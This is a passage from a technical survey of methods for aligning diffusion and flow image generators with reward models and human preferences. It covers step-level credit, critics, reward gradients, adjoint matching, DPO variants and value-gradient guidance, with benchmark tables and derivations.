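The GenEval gains are all small, partly because plain GRPO already comes close to the maximum. PickScore has no such ceiling, and its differences are larger. The second and third rows come from Tong and colleagues, who reran all the methods in one setup. Their Flow-GRPO runs reached 24.02, well above the 23.31 in Deng and colleagues' comparison, so differences between implementations can be as large as the effect of step credit. In the rerun, Flow-GRPO improved on the pretrained model by 2.58 points, and TP-GRPO improved on Flow-GRPO by about a quarter as much.

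TP-GRPO also learned faster. Without a KL penalty, its PickScore after about 700 training steps matched Flow-GRPO's after about 2,300. Its steps take longer, but Tong and colleagues found it was still ahead at equal running times.

### Branching the runs

Another way to isolate a step's effect is to sample that step more than once. If a sampler draws two next states from the same z_t and finishes both runs, a difference in their scores cannot come from anything before the split, since the runs share that history. This method needs no previews because the reward model scores only finished images.

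TreeGRPO applies this idea at several points, so each run splits into a tree. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes the credit for a branch as the average score of the images it leads to, compared with the average for its group of siblings. Suppose one branch leads to images scoring 0.9 and 0.7, and its sibling leads to images scoring 0.5 and 0.3. The branch averages are 0.8 and 0.4, and the average at their parent is 0.6, so the two branches earn +0.2 and −0.2 before scaling. These credits are again step gains, estimated by averaging over random rollouts.

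Trees can also save computation, because their images share early steps. Sixteen separate runs of 10 steps take 160 denoiser calls. A single run that splits in two at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 also produces 16 images but takes only 77 calls. The survey reports that TreeGRPO trained 2.4 times as fast, and that a more flexible method, BranchGRPO, cut training time by 55% while improving alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO. However, images from one tree are less varied, since they start from the same noise and share many steps.

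TempFlow-GRPO keeps the sampler deterministic except at one step, where it draws several alternatives, so any differences among the finished images come from the noise at that step. Testing every step this way takes 190 denoiser calls per prompt with 10 steps and four alternatives at each, compared with 40 for four ordinary runs. Savani and colleagues note that the number of calls grows with the square of the number of steps.

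TempFlow-GRPO also gives more weight to the noisier early steps. Granular-GRPO, a similar method, trains on only the first 8 of 16 steps. Skipping some steps in training seems safe. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, restricting random sampling and training to 8 of the 10 steps slightly improved the results, but restricting them to 4 made the results much worse.

### A critic that reads noisy latents

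Step gains and branches require new estimates for every run. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) instead trains a critic that scores noisy states and learns alongside the generator. The critic starts as a copy of the pretrained diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a learned query added at each of layers 7, 15 and 23 collects information from the image tokens, and a small network turns the three results into one value.

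The critic learns by regression on the final rewards of the generator's own runs, so its target is the plain value under the current weights, which changes as the generator improves. To avoid starting with a useless critic, Liang and colleagues first train it alone for 15 iterations. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this warm-up raised the final GenEval score from 0.542 to 0.639, though warm-ups of 50 and 100 iterations helped less. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 0.589, so the critic helped only after a warm-up.

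Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method from which GRPO took its clipping, updates the generator. The critic's value replaces GRPO's group average, so each prompt needs only one image and a batch can cover more prompts.

With the settings Liang and colleagues use, the critic does not credit a step with its own gain, although they present it as a source of fine-grained credit. The advantage of a step from z_t is the final reward minus the critic's value at z_t, which removes the effect of earlier steps but not the luck of later ones. In the last column of the worked example, the second step would therefore receive +0.2, even though it lowered the estimate from 0.7 to 0.5.

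In return, errors in the critic add noise to the policy gradient but do not bias it. The critic's value V(z_t) does not depend on which z_s the step draws, so its average contribution is V(z_t) times the gradient of the total probability of all possible z_s. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. With single-step gains, the estimate at z_s does depend on the draw, so an error there can bias the update towards the wrong action.

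On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method reached a GenEval score of 0.976, compared with 0.962 for GRPO, while DDPO diverged. On HPSv2.1, it scored 0.364 and GRPO scored 0.360. Its lead over GRPO was larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 0.639 against 0.589 on GenEval and 0.391 against 0.378 on HPSv2.1. All methods generated the same number of images per iteration. The GenEval runs used 3,840 per iteration, or more than a million over 300 iterations.

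To test whether it matters that their critic takes latents as input, Liang and colleagues replaced it with image models that score the pixels of reconstructed previews, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each one, using HPSv2.1 as the reward.

| Training method | Images per prompt | Final HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, no critic | 1 | 0.275 |
| PPO with CLIP as critic | 1 | 0.332 |
| PPO with HPSv2.1 as critic | 1 | 0.350 |
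| PPO with BLIP, another image–text model, as critic | 1 | 0.361 |
| GRPO, no critic | Several | 0.378 |
| PPO with latent critic | 1 | 0.391 |

The pixel critics did much better than training with no critic and one image per prompt, but worse than GRPO, which compares several images for each prompt. Even the reward model that defined the final score was a mediocre critic, probably because early previews look unlike the finished images it was trained on. Only the latent critic beat GRPO, and it computed its values about three times as fast as the pixel critics.

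The critic works better when its final value network receives the noise level t, which its diffusion layers already receive. Adding this input raised the HPSv2.1 score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.350 to 0.364. Without it, the critic would have done worse than GRPO. The trained critic can also steer sampling, which a later section covers.

### Reward over-optimisation

A more efficient training method also exploits the reward model's mistakes faster. When Xue and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and its images took on an unnatural, "oily" look.

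Liang and colleagues found that training on human-preference scores led the model to repeat certain styles, colours and templates. Training on GenEval led it to produce the requested objects with simplified or missing backgrounds, because GenEval's detector does not check the background. This loss of background detail could begin very early in training.

More precise credit may worsen the loss of image quality during fine-tuning, a risk that Deng and colleagues acknowledge for DenseGRPO. After training on GenEval, DenseGRPO's average DeQA score, a model's rating of image quality, was 3.83, compared with 4.01 for Flow-GRPO and 4.07 for the pretrained model. In Tong and colleagues' text-rendering experiment, the branching part of TempFlow-GRPO raised text accuracy from Flow-GRPO's 95.8% to 96.9%, but its DeQA score was 2.76, compared with 3.46 for Flow-GRPO and 3.83 before training. One version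 of TP-GRPO reached 96.5% accuracy with a DeQA score of 3.48, so more precise credit does not always reduce quality relative to Flow-GRPO.

Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with a suitable penalty reached the same high reward as one trained without it. The penalty preserved image quality but made training longer. They conclude that using the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. When they trained on PickScore without it, image quality did not decline, but the images became much less diverse. Xue and colleagues saw little difference when they left the penalty out.

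Liang and colleagues find that the penalty mainly slows over-optimisation. When their runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images had similar faults. They judged this by looking at the images, whereas Liu and colleagues measured quality with several automatic scores. The two studies also had different starting points, because Liang and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance. Their Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model began at a GenEval score of about 0.20 instead of 0.63, so it had to change much more to reach the same reward.

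The reward-tilted distribution may explain why both results are possible. Under it, two images with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the pretrained model. GenEval's detector does not score backgrounds, so a detailed scene and an image with a blank background can both pass. Among passing images, an ideal KL-penalised model would produce the two in the same ratio as the pretrained model. The penalty therefore protects well against faults that the pretrained model almost never produces, but poorly against common ones.

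A second reward can supply information that the first lacks. When Xue and colleagues added the CLIP score to HPSv2.1, FLUX's GenEval score rose to 0.687 instead of falling, though its HPSv2.1 score reached only 0.343. Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, using a critic with a separate output for each reward. The images had richer backgrounds, but each score improved less than when it was the only reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method scored higher than GRPO on GenEval (0.924 versus 0.771) but lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 versus 0.339).

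The second reward delayed the shortcuts and made them milder, but Liang and colleagues report that the shortcuts could still take over with enough training. They therefore recommend stopping early even with several rewards.

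## Fine-tuning by reward gradients and by preference pairs

Policy-gradient methods use only the reward model's score. Most image reward models are neural networks, so they can also supply a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. Training on this gradient usually needs far fewer images. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. Both approaches start from judgements of finished images, so they still need a way to turn those judgements into a training signal for each denoising step.

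### Backpropagating through the sampler

A sampler runs the same network at every denoising step. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's weights by working backward through the decoder and the denoising steps. DRaFT, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, uses this gradient to increase the reward of the finished image. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes AlignProp as a similar end-to-end method.

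The first difficulty is memory. The chain rule requires the activations of every layer at every step, so 50 steps take roughly 50 times as much memory as one. DRaFT stores only the latent that enters each step and recomputes the activations later, which takes extra computation. It also trains small LoRA additions instead of all the weights.

Second, the gradient can become unstable, because each step backwards multiplies it by a matrix of derivatives. If each multiplication made it 1.2 times as long, it would grow sixfold over 10 steps and about 9,000-fold over 50. In the two-outcome example, a deterministic sampler sends starting values just above and just below 0 to opposite outcomes, so the derivative of the result is very large near 0 and almost zero elsewhere.

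Clark and colleagues found that gradients did grow with the number of steps, and that clipping them solved only part of the problem. Their variant DRaFT-K therefore backpropagates through only the last K steps. On the aesthetic score, results got worse as K rose above 10, and K = 1 (DRaFT-1) gave the most reward per unit of compute. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, makes several copies of the finished image, adds a little noise to each, denoises each in one step and combines the gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation.

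ReFL, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops the run at a random late step, scores the one-step preview and backpropagates through that step alone. This takes little memory, but the preview's bias carries over to the gradient. In the earlier example with the reward x², the preview at t = 0.8 and z = 0.8 is 0.245, and the reward's gradient there is 0.49. ReFL would push the preview towards +1, even though both real outcomes already score 1. Using only late steps reduces this error.

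Truncating the gradient leaves the early steps with little supervision. DRaFT-1 takes its gradient from only the last of 50 steps, and in Clark and colleagues' implementation ReFL never takes its gradient from the first 30. The early steps still change, because the same weights are used at every noise level. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained LoRA weights for only part of a run, they found that the weights affected the whole process and had to be active in the early steps too. But the truncated gradient contains no information about how an early choice, such as the layout, affected the reward.

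DRTune, which the survey by Liu and colleagues describes, reaches earlier steps by blocking the gradient at the network's input. The gradient then passes back unchanged through only the z_t term of each update z_t − Δ · v, so it cannot explode. But it omits how a change at one step alters the velocities at later ones.

Lee and colleagues find that reward gradients have low variance but can be badly biased at high noise, where they depend on previews. They find the opposite problem with policy gradients, whose estimates are unbiased but have higher variance as the sample becomes cleaner.

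Clark and colleagues report that their approach, which uses the reward's gradient, maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. In their test on 45 prompts naming common animals, the images improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. Shrinking the LoRA weights after training worked better against this collapse than a KL penalty or early stopping.

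### Adjoint matching

Adjoint matching, from Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) in *Adjoint Matching*, gives every step its own target. It first generates a sample with the current model, using a stochastic sampler that adds noise of strength √(2t/(1 − t)). It then computes the gradient of the reward at the finished sample, g_0 = ∇r(z_0)/α, and carries it back along the run:

g_{t+Δ} = g_t − Δ J_tᵀ g_t.

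Here J_t is the matrix of derivatives of 2v_ref(z_t, t) + z_t/(1 − t), the pretrained velocity adapted to the stochastic sampler. Finally, the training program treats the run and the gradients as fixed data and adjusts the model by weighted least squares so that

v_θ(z_t, t) ≈ v_ref(z_t, t) − (t/(1 − t)) g_t.

This has the same form as the ideal velocity, v − (t/(1 − t)) ∇V_t/α, with g_t in place of the gradient of the soft value. To see why the replacement works, hold the sampler's fresh noise fixed, so that z_0 is a function of z_t. Then g_t is the gradient of r(z_0)/α with respect to z_t when the pretrained model does the remaining steps. Differentiating the definition of the soft value gives

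∇V_t/α = E[exp(r(z_0)/α) g_t | z_t] / E[exp(r(z_0)/α) | z_t].

Averaging over pretrained runs with the exponential weights is equivalent to averaging over runs of the ideal aligned model. So once training reaches the ideal model, the average of g_t over that model's own runs is exactly ∇V_t/α, and the regression has nothing left to correct. Adjoint matching thus assesses every step with a direction instead of a score.

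Before that point, the target is approximate. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) calls g_t a surrogate for the true gradient because it leaves out the derivatives of the correction the model has already learned. Leaving them out saves computation and does not change the optimum.

The noise strength matters because, as with the ideal denoising steps, finished samples follow the reward-tilted distribution only if the starting noise does not influence them. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, z_1 determines z_0, and the KL-penalised optimum is the pretrained model itself. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with the noise strength above avoids this bias, and that the trained model can then use any sampler, including a deterministic one.

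They compared several methods by using each to train the same flow model on ImageReward for roughly the same time. The table gives scores on new prompts with deterministic sampling. Diversity is the average distance between image features. The reward weight is the factor that multiplies ImageReward, so a larger weight corresponds to a smaller α.

| Method | CLIP score | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
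| Pretrained model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint matching, reward weight 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, reward weight 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

With the larger weight, adjoint matching scores the same as DRaFT-1 on HPSv2, within the margin of error, and keeps about a third more diversity. Its trade-off between reward and diversity can also be set through α, whereas DRaFT-1 relies on stopping at the right moment. But every method lost diversity. Some loss is inherent in the reward-tilted distribution, which moves probability towards high-scoring images.

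### Preference mode collapse

A model can lose much more diversity than its users would accept. Chen and colleagues use the term preference mode collapse for convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as glossy pictures with nearly the same face. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- Face similarity is the average similarity between generated faces, so lower is better.
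- Style coverage estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated styles match, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- Layout variety is one minus the average overlap of object positions between images from the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev after training with HPSv2.1 as the reward.

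| Model | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The severe collapse occurred in the two policy-gradient methods, not in SRPO and D²-Align, which use reward gradients. This difference does not show that reward gradients are safer, because Chen and colleagues trained SRPO and D²-Align for only 20 steps, against 300 for the others, and SRPO's HPSv2.1 score ended below the untrained model's. DRaFT's near-identical animal pictures show that reward gradients can cause collapse too.

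Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model. HPSv2.1 overrates glossy images, and they noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of such an image. Their method, D²-Align, replaces the hand-picked word with a learned vector b in the reward model's text space. If e is the prompt's vector, e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each scaled to length 1. The corrected reward compares the image with

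ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋),

where ω is 1.5. In the first stage, the generator stays frozen and training adjusts b to raise the corrected score of its images. This probably tilts the reward towards qualities that the pretrained model's images already have. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator learns from the corrected reward.

The second stage also supervises high-noise steps. It adds known noise ε to a generated image, runs one denoising step with the model and subtracts the remaining noise exactly. If the step produces z_s at noise level s, the reconstruction is (z_s − sε)/(1 − s). This differs from the original image only by the model's error over one step, so the reward model receives a fairly sharp image even when t is large.

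Chen and colleagues added the learned vector to DanceGRPO and left the rest of its training unchanged. Face similarity fell from 0.348 to 0.278, and tonal variety rose from 0.259 to 0.437. But the HPSv2.1 score also fell, from 0.361 to 0.319, close to the untrained model's 0.310, so weaker optimisation may account for some of the recovered diversity. D²-Align's results are better evidence that the vector prevents the loss of diversity, since D²-Align kept about two thirds of DanceGRPO's gain in reward and was more diverse than FLUX on all four measures. In a blind comparison of five models, 20 evaluators chose D²-Align's images as the best overall 48.2% of the time.

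### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language modelling, avoids a separate reward model by turning the formula for the reward-tilted distribution around. Solving p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α)/C for the reward gives

r(x) = α log(p*(x)/p(x)) + α log C.

A model that has reached p* therefore implicitly defines the reward, up to an unknown constant C. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so C cancels. Training can then fit the generator directly to people's choices.

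Because a diffusion model's probability for a finished image is too hard to compute, Diffusion-DPO compares whole paths, bounds the resulting loss by an average over single steps, and obtains the noisy states by adding noise to the two finished images. Let ε^w be the noise added to the preferred image, z_t^w the resulting state and ε̂_θ the new model's estimate of the noise. The change in squared error relative to the pretrained model is

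d^w = ‖ε^w − ε̂_θ(z_t^w)‖² − ‖ε^w − ε̂_ref(z_t^w)‖².

With d^l defined in the same way for the rejected image, the loss is

−log σ(−β(d^w − d^l)),

where the positive constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to the pretrained one. The loss falls when the new model denoises the preferred image better, or the rejected image worse, than the pretrained model does. Only the difference counts. With d^w = −0.01 and d^l = 0.02 the loss is the same as with d^w = 0.01 and d^l = 0.04, although in the second case the model has become worse at denoising both images.

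The training program draws the noise level t at random, but the labels "preferred" and "rejected" come from one comparison of the two finished images and are the same at every t.

An intermediate state that leads to the preferred image can be worse than the corresponding state that leads to the rejected one. Suppose the preferred value in the two-outcome example is +1 and the rejected value is −1. With independent noise, the preferred value has the lower z, and hence the lower expected reward, in 36% of pairs at t = 0.8 but almost never at t = 0.2. D3PO, a variant that takes its states from the model's own runs, can therefore reinforce a bad early step that later steps corrected.

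Diffusion-DPO is less prone to this error because its target always points from the noisy state to the preferred image. But it shares a problem with scorers trained on preference pairs. If the preferred image has finer detail but matches the prompt less well, the model learns the poorer match at the high-noise steps.

Diffusion-DPO has still been useful in practice. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models. But its results depend heavily on the setting. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' comparison, DPO slightly lowered the model's PickScore, from 18.15 before training to 17.92.

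### Comparing states with the same parent

Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) asks for a new verdict at each step. From one state z_t it draws several possible next states, and a scorer picks the best and the worst of them, z_s^w and z_s^l. The two share their whole history, so the verdict concerns only the latest step. The DPO loss then uses the probabilities of that step. Because these are Gaussians with the same variance σ_s², the loss simplifies to

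−log σ(β (z_s^w − z_s^l) · (μ_θ − μ_ref)/σ_s²),

where μ_θ and μ_ref are the means of the new and the pretrained step. Training moves the mean in the direction from the worse state to the better one. This is a rough estimate of the value gradient from two points.

SPO depends heavily on its scorer, a version of PickScore that takes the noise level and a decoded preview as input. The scorer is inaccurate at high noise, so SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the 1,000 levels that older diffusion models use. TailorPO also draws its pairs from a shared parent, but it ranks them by applying an ordinary reward model to their denoised estimates. This avoids training a scorer, but blurry previews again cause scoring errors.

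*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* introduces Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), which can train at almost every noise level because its Latent Reward Model needs no previews. LPO draws four next states from each parent and keeps the best and the worst only if their scores differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is higher at high noise, where the sampler adds more noise and the candidates differ more.

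The table compares published Diffusion-DPO and SPO models with LPO. The hours are for A100 GPUs and include training the scorer.

| Method | PickScore, SD 1.5 | GenEval, SD 1.5 | Hours, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | GenEval, SDXL | Hours, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.56 | 42.6% | – | 21.65 | 49.4% | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 43.8% | 240 | 22.22 | 57.8% | 2,560 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 40.5% | 80 | 22.70 | 50.5% | 234 |
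| LPO | 21.69 | 48.4% | 23 | 22.86 | 59.3% | 92 |

The paper uses these hours to claim that LPO trains 2.5 to 28 times as fast as other methods. Both extremes come from SDXL, where LPO is 2.5 times as fast as SPO and 28 times as fast as Diffusion-DPO. These ratios compare complete training recipes, not the time each method needs to reach a given score. LPO has a clear lead on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on SDXL it leads Diffusion-DPO by only 1.5 points, too little to mean much on that benchmark.

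A more informative experiment varied only the noise levels used to train LPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on just the noisiest levels, from 750 to 950, gave a PickScore of 21.54 and a GenEval score of 48.3%, close to LPO's full result. Training on levels 0 to 700 gave 21.02 and 44.9%, and training on levels 0 to 200 gave 20.46 and 40.1%, which is worse than no LPO training. So when training compares states with the same parent, nearly all the benefit comes from the early steps that DRaFT-1 and ReFL leave out. Low-noise training can still work with other methods, since DRaFT-1 does well from the last step alone, but candidates at low noise differ too little for the model to learn much from their ranking.

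LPO also passes its scorer's preferences on to the fine-tuned model. With a scorer trained only on pairs whose winner was at least as good as the loser on aesthetics and prompt match, the fine-tuned model's aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.39, but its GenEval score fell from 48.4% to 45.8%.

### A contrast between two prompts

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DDSPO, a method that obtains a training signal at each step without a reward model or human labels. It turns a prompt c into a damaged version c⁻, for instance by deleting 40% to 70% of its words. The frozen pretrained model generates an image from each prompt, and the training program adds noise to both images. At every noise level, the frozen model's prediction with the full prompt serves as the good example and its prediction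 with the damaged prompt as the bad one.

The loss has the same form as in Diffusion-DPO, with these predictions in place of the true noise:

d^w = ‖ε̂_ref(z_t^w, c) − ε̂_θ(z_t^w, c)‖²,

d^l = ‖ε̂_ref(z_t^l, c⁻) − ε̂_θ(z_t^l, c)‖² − ‖ε̂_ref(z_t^l, c⁻) − ε̂_ref(z_t^l, c)‖².

The first term holds the new model close to the pretrained one. The second pushes its prediction away from what the damaged prompt would produce, much as classifier-free guidance amplifies a prompt's effect. DDSPO therefore assumes that a damaged prompt leads to a worse denoising step. It can strengthen distinctions that the pretrained model already makes between prompts, but its only information about what people like comes from how someone chose to damage the prompt.

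Kim and colleagues compared DDSPO with Diffusion-DPO on identical data, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Diffusion-DPO raised the GenEval score from 42.5% to 48.4%, and DDSPO raised it to 50.5%. Diffusion-DPO, which uses one verdict per image pair for all noise levels, thus achieved about three quarters of DDSPO's gain. On T2I-CompBench, another test of prompt following, Diffusion-DPO raised the score from 0.315 to 0.372, and DDSPO raised it to 0.382. Both methods moved the model's images further from real photographs, as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. The distance rose from 13.05 for the pretrained model to 16.39 with DDSPO and 18.02 with Diffusion-DPO.

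For aesthetic quality, Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to make the images uglier. On SDXL, DDSPO then scored 28.78 on HPSv2, slightly above Diffusion-DPO at 28.55 and below SPO at 29.21, although both of those methods had learned from human choices. They also raised the GenEval score of SANA, a flow model, from 68.1% to 72.7%. They point out that SPO cannot work with a deterministic flow sampler, although a stochastic one like Flow-GRPO's would supply the alternatives SPO needs.

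## Steering a frozen model with value gradients

Fine-tuning builds the gradient of the value into a model's weights. Guidance leaves the weights alone and adds that gradient to each denoising step. A guided step from noise level t works as follows:

1. Compute the velocity v(z_t, t), as in ordinary sampling.
2. Estimate g_t, the gradient of the value at z_t.
3. Set z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ · v(z_t, t) + η g_t, where η is the guidance strength.

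The formula for the ideal velocity implies that η should equal Δt/((1 − t)α), but the values users choose by tuning vary widely. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Kim used a strength of 300 for HPSv2 and 6 for the aesthetic score, which takes much larger values than HPSv2. Guidance methods differ mainly in how they estimate g_t.

### From noisy classifiers to the denoised estimate

Classifier guidance steers samples towards a class, such as "horse". *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used it to trade diversity for image quality, and reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 4.59 on 256×256 ImageNet pictures. The classifier takes the noisy z_t as input and needs its own training (*Generative Models*, 2026). The gradient of its log-probability for the chosen class serves as g_t.

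In the two-outcome example, suppose the chosen class contains only the clean value +1. At z = 0 and t = 0.8, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.31. With α = 1, this shifts the denoised estimate from 0 to exactly +1. Users often multiply the gradient by a factor above 1 to get more recognisable images. A factor of 2 would move the estimate to 2, outside the data. This helps explain why strong classifier guidance reduces diversity.

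*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) raises two objections to classifier guidance. Developers generally cannot use a ready-made classifier, because it was not trained on noisy images. Following a classifier's gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image just enough to fool the classifier. The second objection applies to any reward model whose gradient steers a sampler.

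Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) does not need a noise-trained network. It comes from work on inverse problems, where the goal is to recover a signal from indirect measurements. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026), for example, addresses electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface. By Bayes' rule, the score of z_t given the measurements y is the pretrained score plus ∇ log p(y | z_t). Computing the second term requires averaging over all clean samples compatible with z_t. DPS replaces that average with a single evaluation at the denoised estimate, as *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes.

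For a general reward, this gives

g_t = ∇ r(ẑ_0(z_t)) = D_tᵀ ∇r(ẑ_0),

where the first gradient is with respect to z_t and D_t is the matrix of derivatives of ẑ_0 with respect to z_t. For an image model that works on latents, r also includes the decoder. The sampler therefore has to backpropagate through the reward model, the decoder and the whole denoiser at every step.

*Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that this can greatly increase time and memory, and that the approximation may be inaccurate near pure noise. In Kim's measurements on an H100 GPU, a 1024×1024 image took 54.5 seconds and 43.9 GB with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 83.5 seconds and 66.6 GB with Large. Some methods skip the pass through the denoiser by replacing D_t with the identity matrix. In the two-outcome example with rewards of 2 and 0, D_t is only 0.29 at t = 0.8 and z = 0.8, so this shortcut would make the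 gradient 3.4 times too large.

### Why the gradient is least accurate at high noise

Kim's error analysis starts from the covariance formula introduced earlier for the gradient of the plain value. The formula follows from how the probabilities of the compatible clean samples change when z_t moves:

∇ log p(z_0 | z_t) = ((1 − t)/t²)(z_0 − ẑ_0).

Moving z_t in some direction thus makes the clean samples that lie in that direction more likely. Differentiating the average reward and substituting this expression gives

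∇U_t(z_t) = ((1 − t)/t²) E[r(z_0)(z_0 − ẑ_0) | z_t] = ((1 − t)/t²) Cov[z_0, r(z_0) | z_t].

Applying the same result to each coordinate of z_0 shows that D_t = ((1 − t)/t²) Cov[z_0 | z_t]. The DPS gradient is therefore the covariance of z_0 with a linear approximation of the reward around ẑ_0. If r̄ is that approximation, the error is

g_t − ∇U_t = −((1 − t)/t²) Cov[z_0, r(z_0) − r̄(z_0) | z_t].

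DPS is exact for a linear reward, but otherwise it omits the effect of the reward's curvature. This error is the gradient's counterpart of the Jensen gap. With the reward x², both clean values in the example score 1, so the true gradient is zero everywhere. At t = 0.8 and z = 0.8, DPS gives a gradient of 0.14 and, with α = 1, moves the denoised estimate from 0.24 to 0.71 without increasing the reward.

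A learned scorer's error comes from the mismatch between its training images, with distribution q, and the generator's samples, with distribution p. Its gradient differs from the correct one by

((1 − t)/t²)(Cov_q − Cov_p)[z_0, r(z_0) | z_t].

In the earlier example of such a mismatch, +1 has a reward of 2, −1 has a reward of 0, and +1 is four times as common as −1 in the training set. A perfectly trained scorer then has a gradient of 0.14 at t = 0.8 and z = 0.8, about half the correct value of 0.29.

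In both formulas, the factor (1 − t)/t² shrinks towards zero at high noise, but the ideal guidance strength cancels it, so the error in the steered estimate depends only on the covariance. More noise leaves more clean samples compatible with z_t, so both errors can be larger. At low noise, nearly all the compatible samples are alike and the errors vanish.

Training a network to predict the gradient directly does not avoid the problem. Adjoint guidance flow, a method for steering robots, follows one deterministic path from z_t, computes the reward gradient at the end, carries it back to z_t, and trains a network to predict the result. According to Kim's formula, this target is 4.1 times as long as it should be at t = 0.8 for Gaussian data with variance 1 and a linear reward.

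Nobody knows the exact value for a real image model, so Kim measured how much one guided step raised the expected HPSv2 score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Steps that used DPS or the stitched scorer StitchVM raised it less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. This fits the analysis, although the smaller gain could also mean that one step at high noise has little influence on the result.

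### Reading the value one step ahead

VaLoP, Kim's method, evaluates a learned scorer where it is more accurate. The sampler first takes a provisional step to a less noisy state,

z_s = z_t − (t − s) v(z_t, t),

and computes the scorer's gradient g_s there. But guidance has to change z_t, so VaLoP carries the gradient back through the step:

g_t = g_s − (t − s) Jᵀ g_s.

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to z_t. The second term corrects for how z_s changes with z_t, and computing it takes one backward pass through the denoiser.

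Setting s = t gives ordinary guidance with the scorer, and setting s = 0 gives DPS, provided the scorer matches the reward on clean samples. Kim uses s = 0.6t and proves that the average mismatch between the clean samples compatible with a state under q and those compatible with it under p cannot grow as the noise falls. This is the reason for looking ahead.

The lookahead adds its own error because it replaces all the possible next states with one. In the two-outcome example with rewards of 2 and 0, an exact scorer and DPS both give the correct gradient of 0.29 at t = 0.8 and z = 0.8, but VaLoP with the same exact scorer gives 0.41. The lookahead can help only when the scorer's errors are larger than the error it adds.

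With real scorers, they apparently are. The table shows Kim's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2 as the reward and 100 denoising steps. All scores except GenEval are averages over 200 prompts with three seeds each.

| Source of the gradient | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.286 | 22.65 | 0.987 | 0.694 | – | – |
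| DPS | 0.361 | 23.54 | 1.130 | 0.711 | 54.5 | 43.9 GB |
| StitchVM at z_t | 0.366 | 23.28 | 1.302 | 0.647 | 17.8 | 18.9 GB |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 23.77 | 1.332 | 0.726 | 30.4 | 24.6 GB |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 23.72 | 1.333 | 0.702 | 15.4 | 18.6 GB |

VaLoP-Fast replaces the backward pass through the denoiser with a small network that predicts the correction. The correction depends on the reward only through g_s, so a network trained with HPSv2 also works for other rewards. The timings slightly favour Kim's methods over DPS because DPS ran on less optimised code.

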